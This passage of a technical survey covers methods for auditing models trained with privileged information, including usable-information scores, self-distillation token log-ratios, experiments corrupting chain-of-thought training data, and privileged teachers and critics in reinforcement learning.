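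*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with intercepted messages. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else, it is almost useless. Likewise, a worked solution adds no information to a mathematics problem in the ordinary sense, but it can add a great deal for a model that cannot solve the problem.

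For a class of models $\mathcal V$, such as all the models that fine-tuning a particular network could produce, the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any member can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)\big].$$

What $x^*$ adds beyond $x$ is the reduction in that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X^*\to Y\mid X)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,X^*).$$

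*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this conditional form because scoring the two inputs separately and subtracting can give the wrong result. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when two fair coins match, and $x$ records one coin and $x^*$ the other. Each coin alone carries zero bits about the answer, so the difference between the separate scores is zero. But a model that already has $x$ gains one bit from $x^*$.

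To estimate the quantity, an auditor fine-tunes two copies of the same network. One copy predicts $y$ from $x$ with $x^*$ left blank, and the other predicts $y$ from both $x$ and $x^*$. The auditor compares the average log-probabilities the two copies assign to $y$ on held-out examples. Xu and colleagues proved that such estimates become more accurate with more data and simpler model classes.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, developed a version for single examples. With $f$ for the copy trained on $x$ alone and $f^*$ for the copy trained on both inputs, its conditional form is

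$$\log_2 f^*(y\mid x,x^*)-\log_2 f(y\mid x).$$

In the biopsy case, the scores for four held-out images might look like this.

| Image (invented figures) | Probability of the correct diagnosis from the image | From the image and report | Added by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.08 bits |
| Blurred | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 bits |
| Unusual cells | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| Report filed under the wrong patient | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.00 bits |

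The reports add 0.38 bits on average, mostly on the two hard images. The case with the negative score is worth checking. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences had the wrong label.

They also measured how much information inputs share. In a hate-speech dataset, a list of 50 offensive words gave BERT, an older language model, 0.490 bits of information about the label. Once BERT also had the text's overall sentiment, the words still added 0.482 bits, so sentiment accounted for almost none of that information.

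Training for too long can distort the estimate. In the paper's experiments, overtraining sharply reduced usable information but barely changed accuracy, because the models became less certain of correct labels well before they began to choose wrong ones. An auditor should therefore stop training each copy when its held-out loss is lowest.

Researchers have applied the same score to written explanations. *REV* (2022) uses it because an explanation that restates the label can raise accuracy without adding justification. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) scored questions and answers that help a model rewrite negative thoughts, and found positive averages on three datasets.

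Worked solutions that state the final answer would all get nearly the same score, which reflects only how hard the problem is without help. A comparison of accuracy with and without $x^*$ has the same limitation. The score is more useful for partial information, such as a pathologist's report or a hint without the answer. Even then, it measures how much $x^*$ could help, not how much of it a student would retain.

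### Whether a more likely step is a better step

A token's log-ratio describes how a prediction changes when the prompt contains more information. Many training methods also treat it as a measure of how much the token helps. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* that a token's value is instead the model's chance of success after writing it. A correct solution can score badly just because the teacher would have worded it differently.

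In one case, a log-ratio does rank tokens by value. Let $q_1(v)$ be how often token $v$ appears at some point among attempts that go on to succeed, and $q_0(v)$ how often it appears among those that go on to fail. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)}=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}\mid v)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a student is equally likely to factor or expand an equation, and succeeds 60% of the time after factoring and 40% after expanding, the score for factoring is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Putting a correct solution in the prompt differs from selecting successful attempts because the solution also changes the wording, format and length that the model is likely to produce. The log-ratio may therefore rank tokens by any of these.

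Nguyen and colleagues propose three checks, which they ran mainly on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using the 2025 AIME. For each attempt, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token's score was the difference between its log-probabilities under the two explanations.

As a first check of whether the scores track success, Nguyen and colleagues averaged them over each attempt and computed the AUROC for telling correct attempts from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.505, no better than guessing, and 0.474 after adjusting for length. The privileged information was good enough to judge solutions, because a separate judge with the same material picked the better of two about 94% of the time, but the model's token probabilities did not reflect it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the scores for individual tokens must also be wrong. That is likely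 but not certain, because their average, like Qiu and Agarwal's, can hide a few useful scores.

The result was very different for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on biology questions. The teacher received the correct answer, and training used SDPO, a close relative of OPSD. When the model answered directly, the AUROC was 0.924 and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose by 26.8 points. When it could think first, the AUROC was 0.813 and accuracy rose by 28.0 points. The high AUROC may partly come from the final lines of each attempt, where a teacher that knows the answer can easily recognise it. The biology and AIME experiments also differed in model, subject, privileged information and training method, so comparing them can't show that a high AUROC predicts successful training.

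The second check applies to feedback that someone wrote after reading the attempt. Such feedback shares words and ideas with the attempt, which can raise the score whether the attempt is right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore scored each attempt with feedback on a different attempt at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.588 with an attempt's own feedback, and 0.512 and 0.416 with two kinds of feedback from other attempts. The 0.416 rose to 0.587 when they compared only attempts at the same problem. Swapping the feedback removed the circularity, but the score still did not reliably track success.

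The third check is how the training program uses the score. Programs often subtract the average score at each position, which can turn a negative score into a positive one, and they may cap some scores or weight them by the model's uncertainty. In one analysis, the tenth of tokens where the model was most uncertain received 57% to 71% of the total weight. Five ways of adding the scores to the reward gave AIME results between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training on the reward alone. Since the scores were uninformative, these runs don't show how much of the drop came from the way the program used them. Runs with random scores of the same size would provide the missing control.

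### Choosing a score for an audit

Zou and colleagues tested which scores predict OPSD's results before training. They compared up to 16 kinds of privileged information for each of three students on three agent benchmarks and correlated each score with the trained students' success.

- The hint gap correlated well on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps (0.81 to 0.96), but on the other two benchmarks the correlations ranged from −0.56 to 0.71.
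- The average size of the token log-ratios, ignoring their sign, correlated at 0.65 to 0.95 in eight of the nine combinations of student and benchmark. In the ninth it was −0.84.
- The error-step contrast had a positive correlation in all nine, from 0.10 to 0.94. For this score, a judge model marks the mistaken steps in failed attempts. The score is how much more the hint lowers the probability of the student's tokens at those steps than at the same positions in other attempts at the task.

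The difference between the last two scores matters most when some of the information is bad. In a pool that mixed the student's own successes and failures, choosing by error-step contrast did better than choosing at random, while choosing by the size of the log-ratios did worse because failed attempts changed the teacher's predictions most. Robert and Qader suggest that token-level mutual information could also predict which privileged information will narrow the range of solutions a student finds, but as of August 2026 they knew of no study that had tested this.

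For a finished model, the auditor can score one fixed set of correct answers with the base model, the trained model and the matched control. If each model is scored on its own answers instead, the scores may differ only because the answers differ. As with the hint gap, the auditor should report both log-probabilities as well as their difference, because reliance also falls if training makes the answers less likely with the hint.

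| Question for the audit | Suitable score | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often, at least, would the model solve a problem where unaided successes are too rare to count? | Total hint reliance and its bound | The bound is close to zero for most long answers |
| Which of several hints changes the model's correct answers least? | Hint reliance per token | It guarantees nothing about unaided success |
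| Which parts of an answer depend on the hint? | Token log-ratios | A positive value does not mean a better step |
| Does $x^*$ tell this kind of model anything that $x$ does not? | Conditional usable information | It needs two training runs and an $x^*$ that does not state the answer |
| Which privileged information should a developer train with? | Error-step contrast | It depends on a judge that can find the errors |

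## Testing what a student learned from written reasoning

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be privileged information too. In OPSD only the teacher reads it, but a developer can also train the student to write it. The trained student may then write similar reasoning before it answers, or answer directly. Even if it writes reasoning, its answer may not depend on that reasoning, just as a model can use a hint without mentioning it.

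### Three ways to train on reasoning

The simplest method is to copy a stronger model. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

1. A reasoning model attempts difficult problems, writing long reasoning and then a solution.
2. A program keeps the responses with correct answers.
3. The student learns to predict each whole response, token by token, from the problem alone.
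4. In the test, the student writes its own reasoning.

With 17,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 16.7% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) needs no stronger model because the model writes its own training text, sometimes after being shown the answer.

1. The model reads about ten examples of reasoning, then writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
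2. A program keeps the responses that reach the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program puts the right answer in the prompt, and the model writes a rationale that leads to it.
4. The program deletes that answer from the prompt, so the training example looks as if the model had reasoned unaided.
5. The original model trains on both sets of responses, and the resulting model starts the next round.

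One prompt contains the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. According to the accompanying rationale, the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout.

STaR uses the known answer twice, as a filter in step 2 and as a hint in step 3. Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with and without the hint.

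| Training | CommonsenseQA (five-choice questions) | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without the hint | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with the hint | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The hint added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K, where hinted rationales made up very little of the training data. When the training prompts left out the worked examples, the hint added 9 points on CommonsenseQA, raising the score from 60.9% to 69.9%. Without the hint, STaR in that setting barely beat training on answers.

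The answers-only model is also an imperfect control, because it writes no reasoning during the test. Its lower score could mean that it learned less or that it couldn't work through the problem before answering. A right answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Some rationales just asserted that the chosen option had whatever property the question asked for.

The third method removes the reasoning gradually. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) illustrates it with 12 × 34, which a model first learns to solve by writing 48 + 360 and then 408.

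1. The model trains on the problem, the intermediate steps and the answer.
2. The program deletes the first token of the steps from the training text, and training continues.
3. The program keeps deleting tokens from the front at a steady pace.
4. When no steps remain, the model goes straight from the problem to the answer.

| Model and task | Answers only | Reasoning gradually removed | Reasoning written out |
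|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 5-digit multiplication | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% |

These three columns separate the effects that the STaR comparison mixes. For Mistral, training on reasoning added 13 points even when the model wrote no reasoning in the test, and writing it out added another 17. For Phi-3, the gains were 3 and 43 points, so that model still needed to write out its reasoning. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to predict a teacher's internal states instead of its text, but it reached only 10% on 5-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small.

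An auditor should check the training time behind such figures. For 7-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues removed eight of the 148 reasoning tokens with each pass through the data, so removing them all takes about 19 passes. The control trained only on answers should get as many passes.

### Corrupting the reasoning on purpose

To find out which part of the reasoning helped, a developer can train matched students on damaged copies of it.

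| Training text | What the student loses | What it means if the student still does well |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | All the reasoning | The reasoning contributed little |
| Right answers with corrupted steps | Correct steps | The gain did not require correct steps |
| Shuffled steps | The order of the argument | The gain did not require that order |
| Another problem's reasoning | Any connection to the problem | Form, length or extra computation produced the gain |

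The share of the gain that survives is

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{U(M_{\text{corrupted}})-U(M_{\text{answers}})}{U(M_{\text{intact}})-U(M_{\text{answers}})} .$$

If a student scores 50% after training on answers alone, 70% with intact reasoning and 65% with corrupted reasoning, then corrupted reasoning preserves three quarters of the gain from intact reasoning (15 of 20 points). This ratio becomes unreliable when intact reasoning adds only a point or two.

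To test whether the finished model uses its written reasoning, an auditor can stop it before it answers, replace the reasoning with reasoning about another problem, and let it finish. If the answers stay the same, they did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues tested the broadest set of corruptions, using 4,618 correct responses from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The table shows the student's average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

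| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2% |
| Intact responses | 66.3% |
| Responses with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5% |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% for the base model, but the model's four scores average 54.2%. With the corrected figure, students trained on responses with wrong answers kept about 74% of the gain over the base model, and those trained on shuffled steps kept 16%. If the reference is instead the student trained on responses with deleted steps, the shares are 81% and 39%. An audit should therefore state which reference it used when it reports a share.

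Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Their digit experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that random errors can cancel out in training. With 70% of digits replaced at random, the right digit appears 37% of the time (30% because it survives and 7% because it returns by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learns the average therefore still favours the right digit. When every digit is replaced, all ten are equally likely and the score falls sharply. The same error repeated throughout would not cancel out. Shuffling the steps also damages content, because a step may use a result that has not appeared yet.

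Responses with wrong answers usually contain many correct steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) tested how errors affect learning by adding them in a controlled way, and the students' performance declined steadily. Still, its students, which had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, often learned more from a model's reasoning that led to wrong answers than from correct human solutions. Wording was part of the reason, since paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble the student's own output made them more useful.

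*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) divided responses to 3,000 mathematics problems into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect responses, and trained separate students on each set. Training on the incorrect set produced most of the gain that training on the correct set did, and the pattern extended to science and programming. The two sets probably also differ in difficulty, because harder problems get more wrong answers.

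Differences in dataset size can mislead in the same way. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), students trained on a full set of about 1,000 responses scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, while students trained on only the 421 correct ones scored 43.3%. The full set had more than twice as many examples and more long attempts at hard problems. It would have been fairer to compare the correct responses with a random 421 from the full set.

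### Reasoning about the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a log of the steps that a standard search algorithm called A* took to solve it, and the resulting path. In a second version of the data, they paired each maze with the log of a different maze, so the reasoning had no connection to the problem. Because the logs follow exact rules, a program could check every step the trained models wrote.

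| Maze type and training text | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Without loops, path only | 10.0% | |
| Without loops, right log | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops, another maze's log | 83.3% | 0% |
| With loops, right log | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| With loops, another maze's log | 89.1% | 0% |

On mazes without loops, training on unrelated logs added 73 points over training on paths alone, slightly more than training on the right logs did. The content of the logs cannot explain that gain. The models may have used the extra tokens for computation, or they may have benefited from having much more text to learn from. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

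When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs in a smaller dataset, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped logs increased. They take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model trained on the right logs solved 89.1% of mazes with loops, up from 56.2%, but the share of valid logs among its correct answers fell to 43.4%.

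These are small models on one artificial task, but *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a similar result for pretrained models answering questions, where training on incorrect reasoning worked better than training on correct reasoning. STaR is a counterexample. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied responses, more of the responses reached right answers through bad reasoning, and students trained on them did worse. In arithmetic, the students' written working became meaningless and their progress stalled.

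The experiments suggest that most of the gain from long reasoning came from its form, at least when the student already knew the relevant mathematics. Content mattered more in arithmetic, where each step uses a number from the previous one. An auditor therefore has to run the corruptions on the task being audited.

### Students that express less doubt

If students mainly learn the form of the reasoning, it matters how the teacher writes when it already knows the answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 100 problems with different amounts of help. They counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

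| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words per response | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Training the base model on 800 correct responses written without help lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training it instead on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view lowered the score to 20.2%. The responses written with help were also about one-sixth as long, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of expressions of doubt.

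A more direct test penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning, even in correct attempts. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than after self-distillation. Discouraging these words can therefore lower scores, but the test doesn't show how much of the drop after self-distillation has this cause.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), trained models on 800 of their own correct responses written without expressed doubt. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. But when Li, Cao and colleagues removed phrases such as "wait" from finished reasoning, their student's score fell by only 3.3 points. One likely reason is that the edited reasoning still contained the changes of direction, while a model that writes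 without doubt may never change direction. Their student was also new to long reasoning, so it had no habit of changing direction to lose.

On-policy training can have the same effect. Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost about 40% of its score on the 2024 AIME after SDPO with full solutions. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur and colleagues report relative losses of up to 17% after OPSD, with the largest for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. That model's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher without solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher had them.

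Expressing less doubt can accompany better performance. SDPO made answers shorter and more accurate in chemistry, where the dataset has only six question types and the test questions resemble the training ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that reconsidering matters more when problems are varied or unfamiliar. In their math experiments, SDPO quickly raised training scores on sets of up to 128 problems, but scores on unseen competition problems fell most when the training set was smallest.

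### Measuring reconsideration

The easiest measure to compute is the number of doubt words per 1,000 tokens. Using a rate corrects for length, since shorter answers tend to contain fewer doubt words. In the table above, the full solution reduced the count per response by 95%, but the rate by only 66%. For Kaur and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model, "wait" appeared 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 after learning from the larger teacher without solutions, and 2.54 after learning from it with solutions.

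Word counts can identify a change in style without explaining a loss of accuracy. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that OPSD reduced the rate of words that signal reconsidering from 10.3 to 7.9 and the 2025 AIME score from 38.1% to 33.9%. When they left the half of the tokens where the student was most uncertain out of the training loss, the rate recovered to 10.7 but the score stayed at 33.9%. They argue that this student kept reconsidering but lost the teacher's corrections at the most important points. Zhang and colleagues report that in AMPLE-MATH the teacher suppressed these words both when training helped and when it hurt, so suppression alone did not predict the outcome.

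The second measure, the rate of branching points, requires the model's token probabilities. Kaur and colleagues call a position a fork if the most probable next token has a probability below 25%, and a lock if that probability is above 65%. For example, a position is a fork if the model gives "so", "but", "wait" and "then" 20% each, and a lock if it gives "so" 80%.

For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode, putting the full solution in the teacher's prompt lowered the median fork rate from about 8.3% to 3.5% and raised the lock rate from 69% to 77%. Both rates barely changed for a related model that answers without a thinking phase. These figures describe the teacher's predictions. An auditor should compute the rates for the base model, the trained model and the matched control on the same set of texts to find out what the student learned. The auditor should also read a sample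 of the forks, because some are only choices between synonyms.

The third measure is accuracy at different limits on answer length. Kaur and colleagues tested models with limits from 4,096 to 38,912 tokens. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, OPSD students did about as well as their base models or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did the same or worse, and their answers were much shorter. A developer who tested only with a short limit could therefore report an improvement in a model that had lost the benefit of thinking longer. Training with final answers instead of full solutions produced smaller gains at short limits and smaller losses at long ones.

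An auditor can usually get the whole curve by generating one set of responses at the longest limit, then grading them again as if they had stopped at each shorter limit. The matched control needs the same test, because training on short attempts could itself shorten a model's answers. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments with their larger teacher, all the students trained on attempts of at most 4,096 tokens, but their answers became much shorter only when the teacher had the solutions.

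## Auditing policies trained with a simulator's full state

A simulator's full state includes things that a robot or self-driving car cannot observe in use, such as a pedestrian behind a van or how slippery the ground is. Researchers call this limitation partial observability. A policy, the rule that chooses actions, can partly compensate by using its history of observations and actions. From this history it could in principle compute a belief, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in.

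Developers use the full state in two main ways. The student policy can imitate the actions of a teacher policy that receives the state, or it can learn from rewards with the help of a critic that receives the state. Developers discard the teacher or critic after training, so the finished policy never receives the state directly.

A student of a privileged teacher may copy actions that make sense only with knowledge of the full state, such as driving fast past a parked van when only the teacher has the information that nobody is behind it. The teacher also never demonstrates looking, as in the two-door case. A privileged critic gives the student no actions to copy, but it can misestimate how useful an action was, and training may then discourage the student from looking before it acts.

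### What students recovered from their own observations

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a driving teacher that received a map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around it. The student received images from one forward-facing camera, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". It learned to predict the points the teacher would steer towards. The table shows how many test routes each version of the student completed in an unfamiliar town and new weather.

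| How the student trained | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Imitated the simulator's autopilot directly | 20% |
| Imitated the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Also had the teacher label the student's own driving | 64% |
| Had the teacher's answer for every possible command instead | 96% |
| Had both | 100% |

The gain came from querying a teacher that had a map about situations and commands that the recordings did not cover. Having such a teacher did not help by itself. The autopilot also used the simulator's internal state, so every student in the table learned from privileged information, and the figures don't measure how much that information contributed.

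On a harder benchmark with regular traffic, the student completed 94% of routes in familiar weather and the teacher completed 95%. In new weather, the student completed 62% and the teacher 93%. Weather changes the camera image but not the map, so the student's score probably fell because it misinterpreted the images. Better vision could recover those points, but not points lost because the camera cannot show the hidden information.

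*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy for a four-legged robot and gave it a summary of the hidden physics, including the load, motor strength and friction. A second network then learned to estimate this summary from the robot's last half-second of movement. This is possible because the same motor command moves a leg differently on a slippery floor. On the real robot, the estimate replaces the true summary. The success rates below come from simulation.

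| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With the true summary | 76.2% |
| With the estimated summary (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Trained without the hidden physics | 62.4% |
| RMA with the estimation turned off | 52.1% |

If the true summary counts as a hint, RMA's hint gap is only 2.7 points. Turning off the estimation lowered performance by 21.4 points, so the policy relies heavily on the summary but can recover most of what it needs from its own movements. The privileged information appears to contribute 11.1 points, but the control also lacked the half-second of history. Kumar and colleagues say that a policy given the raw history performed poorly, but they don't give its score.

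Neither student needed an accurate copy of the state. A version of the robot that estimated the physical quantities directly succeeded only 56.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues had one network predict the map from the camera and another drive from the predicted map, the pair completed at most 65% of routes. Poor decoding of the full state therefore does not prove that a policy lacks the information it needs.

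### Critics that see only the state

The state describes the world but may not include what the policy has observed about it. In the two-door case, the reward is 1 for the right door, −1 for the wrong door and −0.1 for looking, and the state is the position of the reward. Looking doesn't change that position, so a critic given only the state has to assign the same value before and after the policy looks.

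Many training methods evaluate an action by the temporal-difference error, $\delta=r+V_{\text{next}}-V_{\text{now}}$, where $r$ is the immediate reward and $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward. Suppose the student looks in 2% of episodes and always opens the right door in those, but guesses in the rest. Its average reward is $0.02\times0.9=0.018$, and a state-only critic trained on these errors converges to that value for both moments.

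| Action at the start | Error with a state-only critic | Error with a critic that also sees the history |
|---|---|---|
| Look | −0.1 + 0.018 − 0.018 = −0.10 | −0.1 + 1 − 0.018 = 0.88 |
| Guess (average) | 0 − 0.018 = −0.02 | 0 − 0.018 = −0.02 |

Looking earns 0.9 more than guessing, but the state-only critic ranks it lower, so training discourages it. In this example, the ranking stays wrong until the student looks in more than one in nine episodes.

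Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved that state-only critics are generally biased in this way. They also showed that the value such a critic tries to learn is often not well defined, because it depends on how likely each possible history is given the state, and histories have no fixed length. Their correction is to give the critic both the history $h$ and the state $s$. Its estimates then satisfy

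$$V(h)=\mathbb E\big[V(h,S)\mid h\big],$$

so they equal the value of the history when averaged over the states that might lie behind it, and they add no bias to training.

They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks that require memory or information gathering, with 20 runs of each method. In two of the tasks, the agent must visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven. Only the critic with both inputs produced agents that learned these tasks. The state-only critic matched the best method on one task. On the other seven, its agents failed, learned worse behaviour or collapsed during training.

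The critics' values at the fork matched this explanation. The critic with both inputs assigned a higher value to the agent's position after a visit to the priest, while the state-only critic assigned the same value with or without the visit. If a developer has kept the critic, an auditor can run the same test on pairs of moments that differ only in what the agent has found out.

A correct critic doesn't change which policy is best, so its benefit should be faster learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) traces this benefit to aliasing, in which a policy with limited memory treats different histories as the same. For example, a robot that remembers only three camera frames cannot tell whether it checked a doorway ten frames ago. The paper's error bound for an ordinary critic includes aliasing terms that disappear when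 the critic also sees the state. The proof covers only critics that are linear in fixed features. If the explanation holds more widely, giving the policy a longer memory should reduce the state's contribution, which an audit can test.

The critic does not need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the unbiased method to partial signals and proposes two criteria for choosing among them. The theory is less complete for world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), training them with privileged state still lacks a detailed theoretical justification.

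### When imitation does better than reinforcement learning

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, asked when a student should imitate a privileged teacher and when it should learn from rewards without the state. Their answer depends largely on how much chance affects the world. They measure a student's uncertainty about the state by the decodability error,

$$\mathbb E\Big[1-\max_s P(s\mid h)\Big].$$

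If the history makes one state 90% likely, the error at that moment is 0.1.

In their theoretical model, each observation identifies the state except with a small probability $\delta$. If the world changes predictably, later observations correct earlier mistakes, and the student's total loss from uncertainty stays roughly proportional to $\delta$ however long the task lasts. If chance can move the world to any state at every step, old observations become useless and the mistakes add up. For example, a student with an independent 1% chance of misreading the state at each step will make at least one wrong move in about 63% of 100-step episodes.

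The experiments used simulated walkers that see only recent camera frames. Without motor noise, students that learned to imitate a teacher during their own attempts reached the best final scores on all three tasks, in less computing time than reinforcement learning. When the researchers added random noise to every action of a humanoid and a dog, reinforcement learning did better than imitation at the higher noise levels. Giving the students more frames did not help imitation but sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

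For students that would face a moderate amount of motor noise, some teachers trained with more noise gave better results than the teacher trained for the student's conditions. The students could predict these teachers' actions more accurately, probably because the teachers acted similarly in similar states. The action predictor from Weihs and colleagues' method is a useful check alongside decoding the state, because confusing two states does no harm if the teacher would do the same in both.

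### Teachers restricted to what the student can see

A developer can also prevent the mismatch by limiting the teacher. Weihs and colleagues found in a grid world that students learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closer to their own. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to driving by changing a rule-based expert so that it ignored pedestrians and vehicles outside the student's camera view, slowed down in darkness and heavy rain, and kept larger safety margins. They then trained the same student on the same amount of data.

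On long routes, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert's score did not change. On short routes, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The new expert was also more cautious, so the gain may come partly from safer demonstrations. Removing the hidden objects without changing the safety margins would separate the two effects.

*LEAD* required people to decide what the student could see, whereas *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) has the training program learn this.

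1. The teacher acts in the simulator, and the program records what both teacher and student would observe at each moment.
2. Two encoders learn to turn paired observations into nearly identical lists of numbers, and observations from different moments into different lists. Information that only the teacher has does not help with this matching, so the encoders tend to drop it.
3. The policy learns from rewards, using the list from the teacher's encoder. The rewards do not update the encoders.
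4. In use, the same policy reads the list from the student's encoder instead.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, while the student sees only the three in front of it. In CollectHealth, the agent uses a camera to find boxes in a room, and in QuarterCheetah, it runs while seeing half of each image. In the table, DAgger is imitation in which the teacher labels the student's own attempts, and SITT is an earlier method that penalises the teacher for actions the student cannot match.

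| Task | Unrestricted teacher | DAgger student | SITT student | RAIL student | Reinforcement learning without the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 100% | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 100% | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 100% | 84% | 49% | 98% | 78% |
| QuarterCheetah (total reward) | 2,187 | −484 | 721 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

Two further tests support the explanation that hidden information caused the older methods to fail. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teachers, students trained with the older methods matched or came close to their teachers. They also let the rewards update RAIL's encoders, which pushed the teacher's private information back into them. RAIL's teachers still succeeded, but its students fell to 28% on Corners and 18% on TunnelVision.

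They also trained a small network to read the target corner from the teacher's encoded observations in the standard version. It was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The same kind of network always recovered the agent's position, which the student also sees.

RAIL clearly helps a student follow its teacher, but this doesn't show that the state contributed to the student's score. On Corners and TunnelVision, a control trained by reinforcement learning without the state did just as well, so the state added nothing to the success rate. RAIL did better on the other two tasks, but the control had no paired encoders, and on QuarterCheetah the control also used a lower learning rate because training was unstable. Part of RAIL's advantage could therefore come from its architecture or settings.

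The success rate on Corners also doesn't show how much not knowing the target slows the student. The teacher can reach any corner in four moves. A student that has to check the corners in turn needs 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, an average of 16. Both score 100% because the limit is 60 moves, so an auditor should record the number of moves as well.

### Four tests of a finished policy

1. Train a control without the state, with the same architecture, memory and amount of simulated experience, and compare the scores.
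2. Try to decode the hidden variable from the policy's memory in new episodes, before and after it has observed any evidence. The decoder needs controls of its own, because it may learn the task instead of reading the memory.
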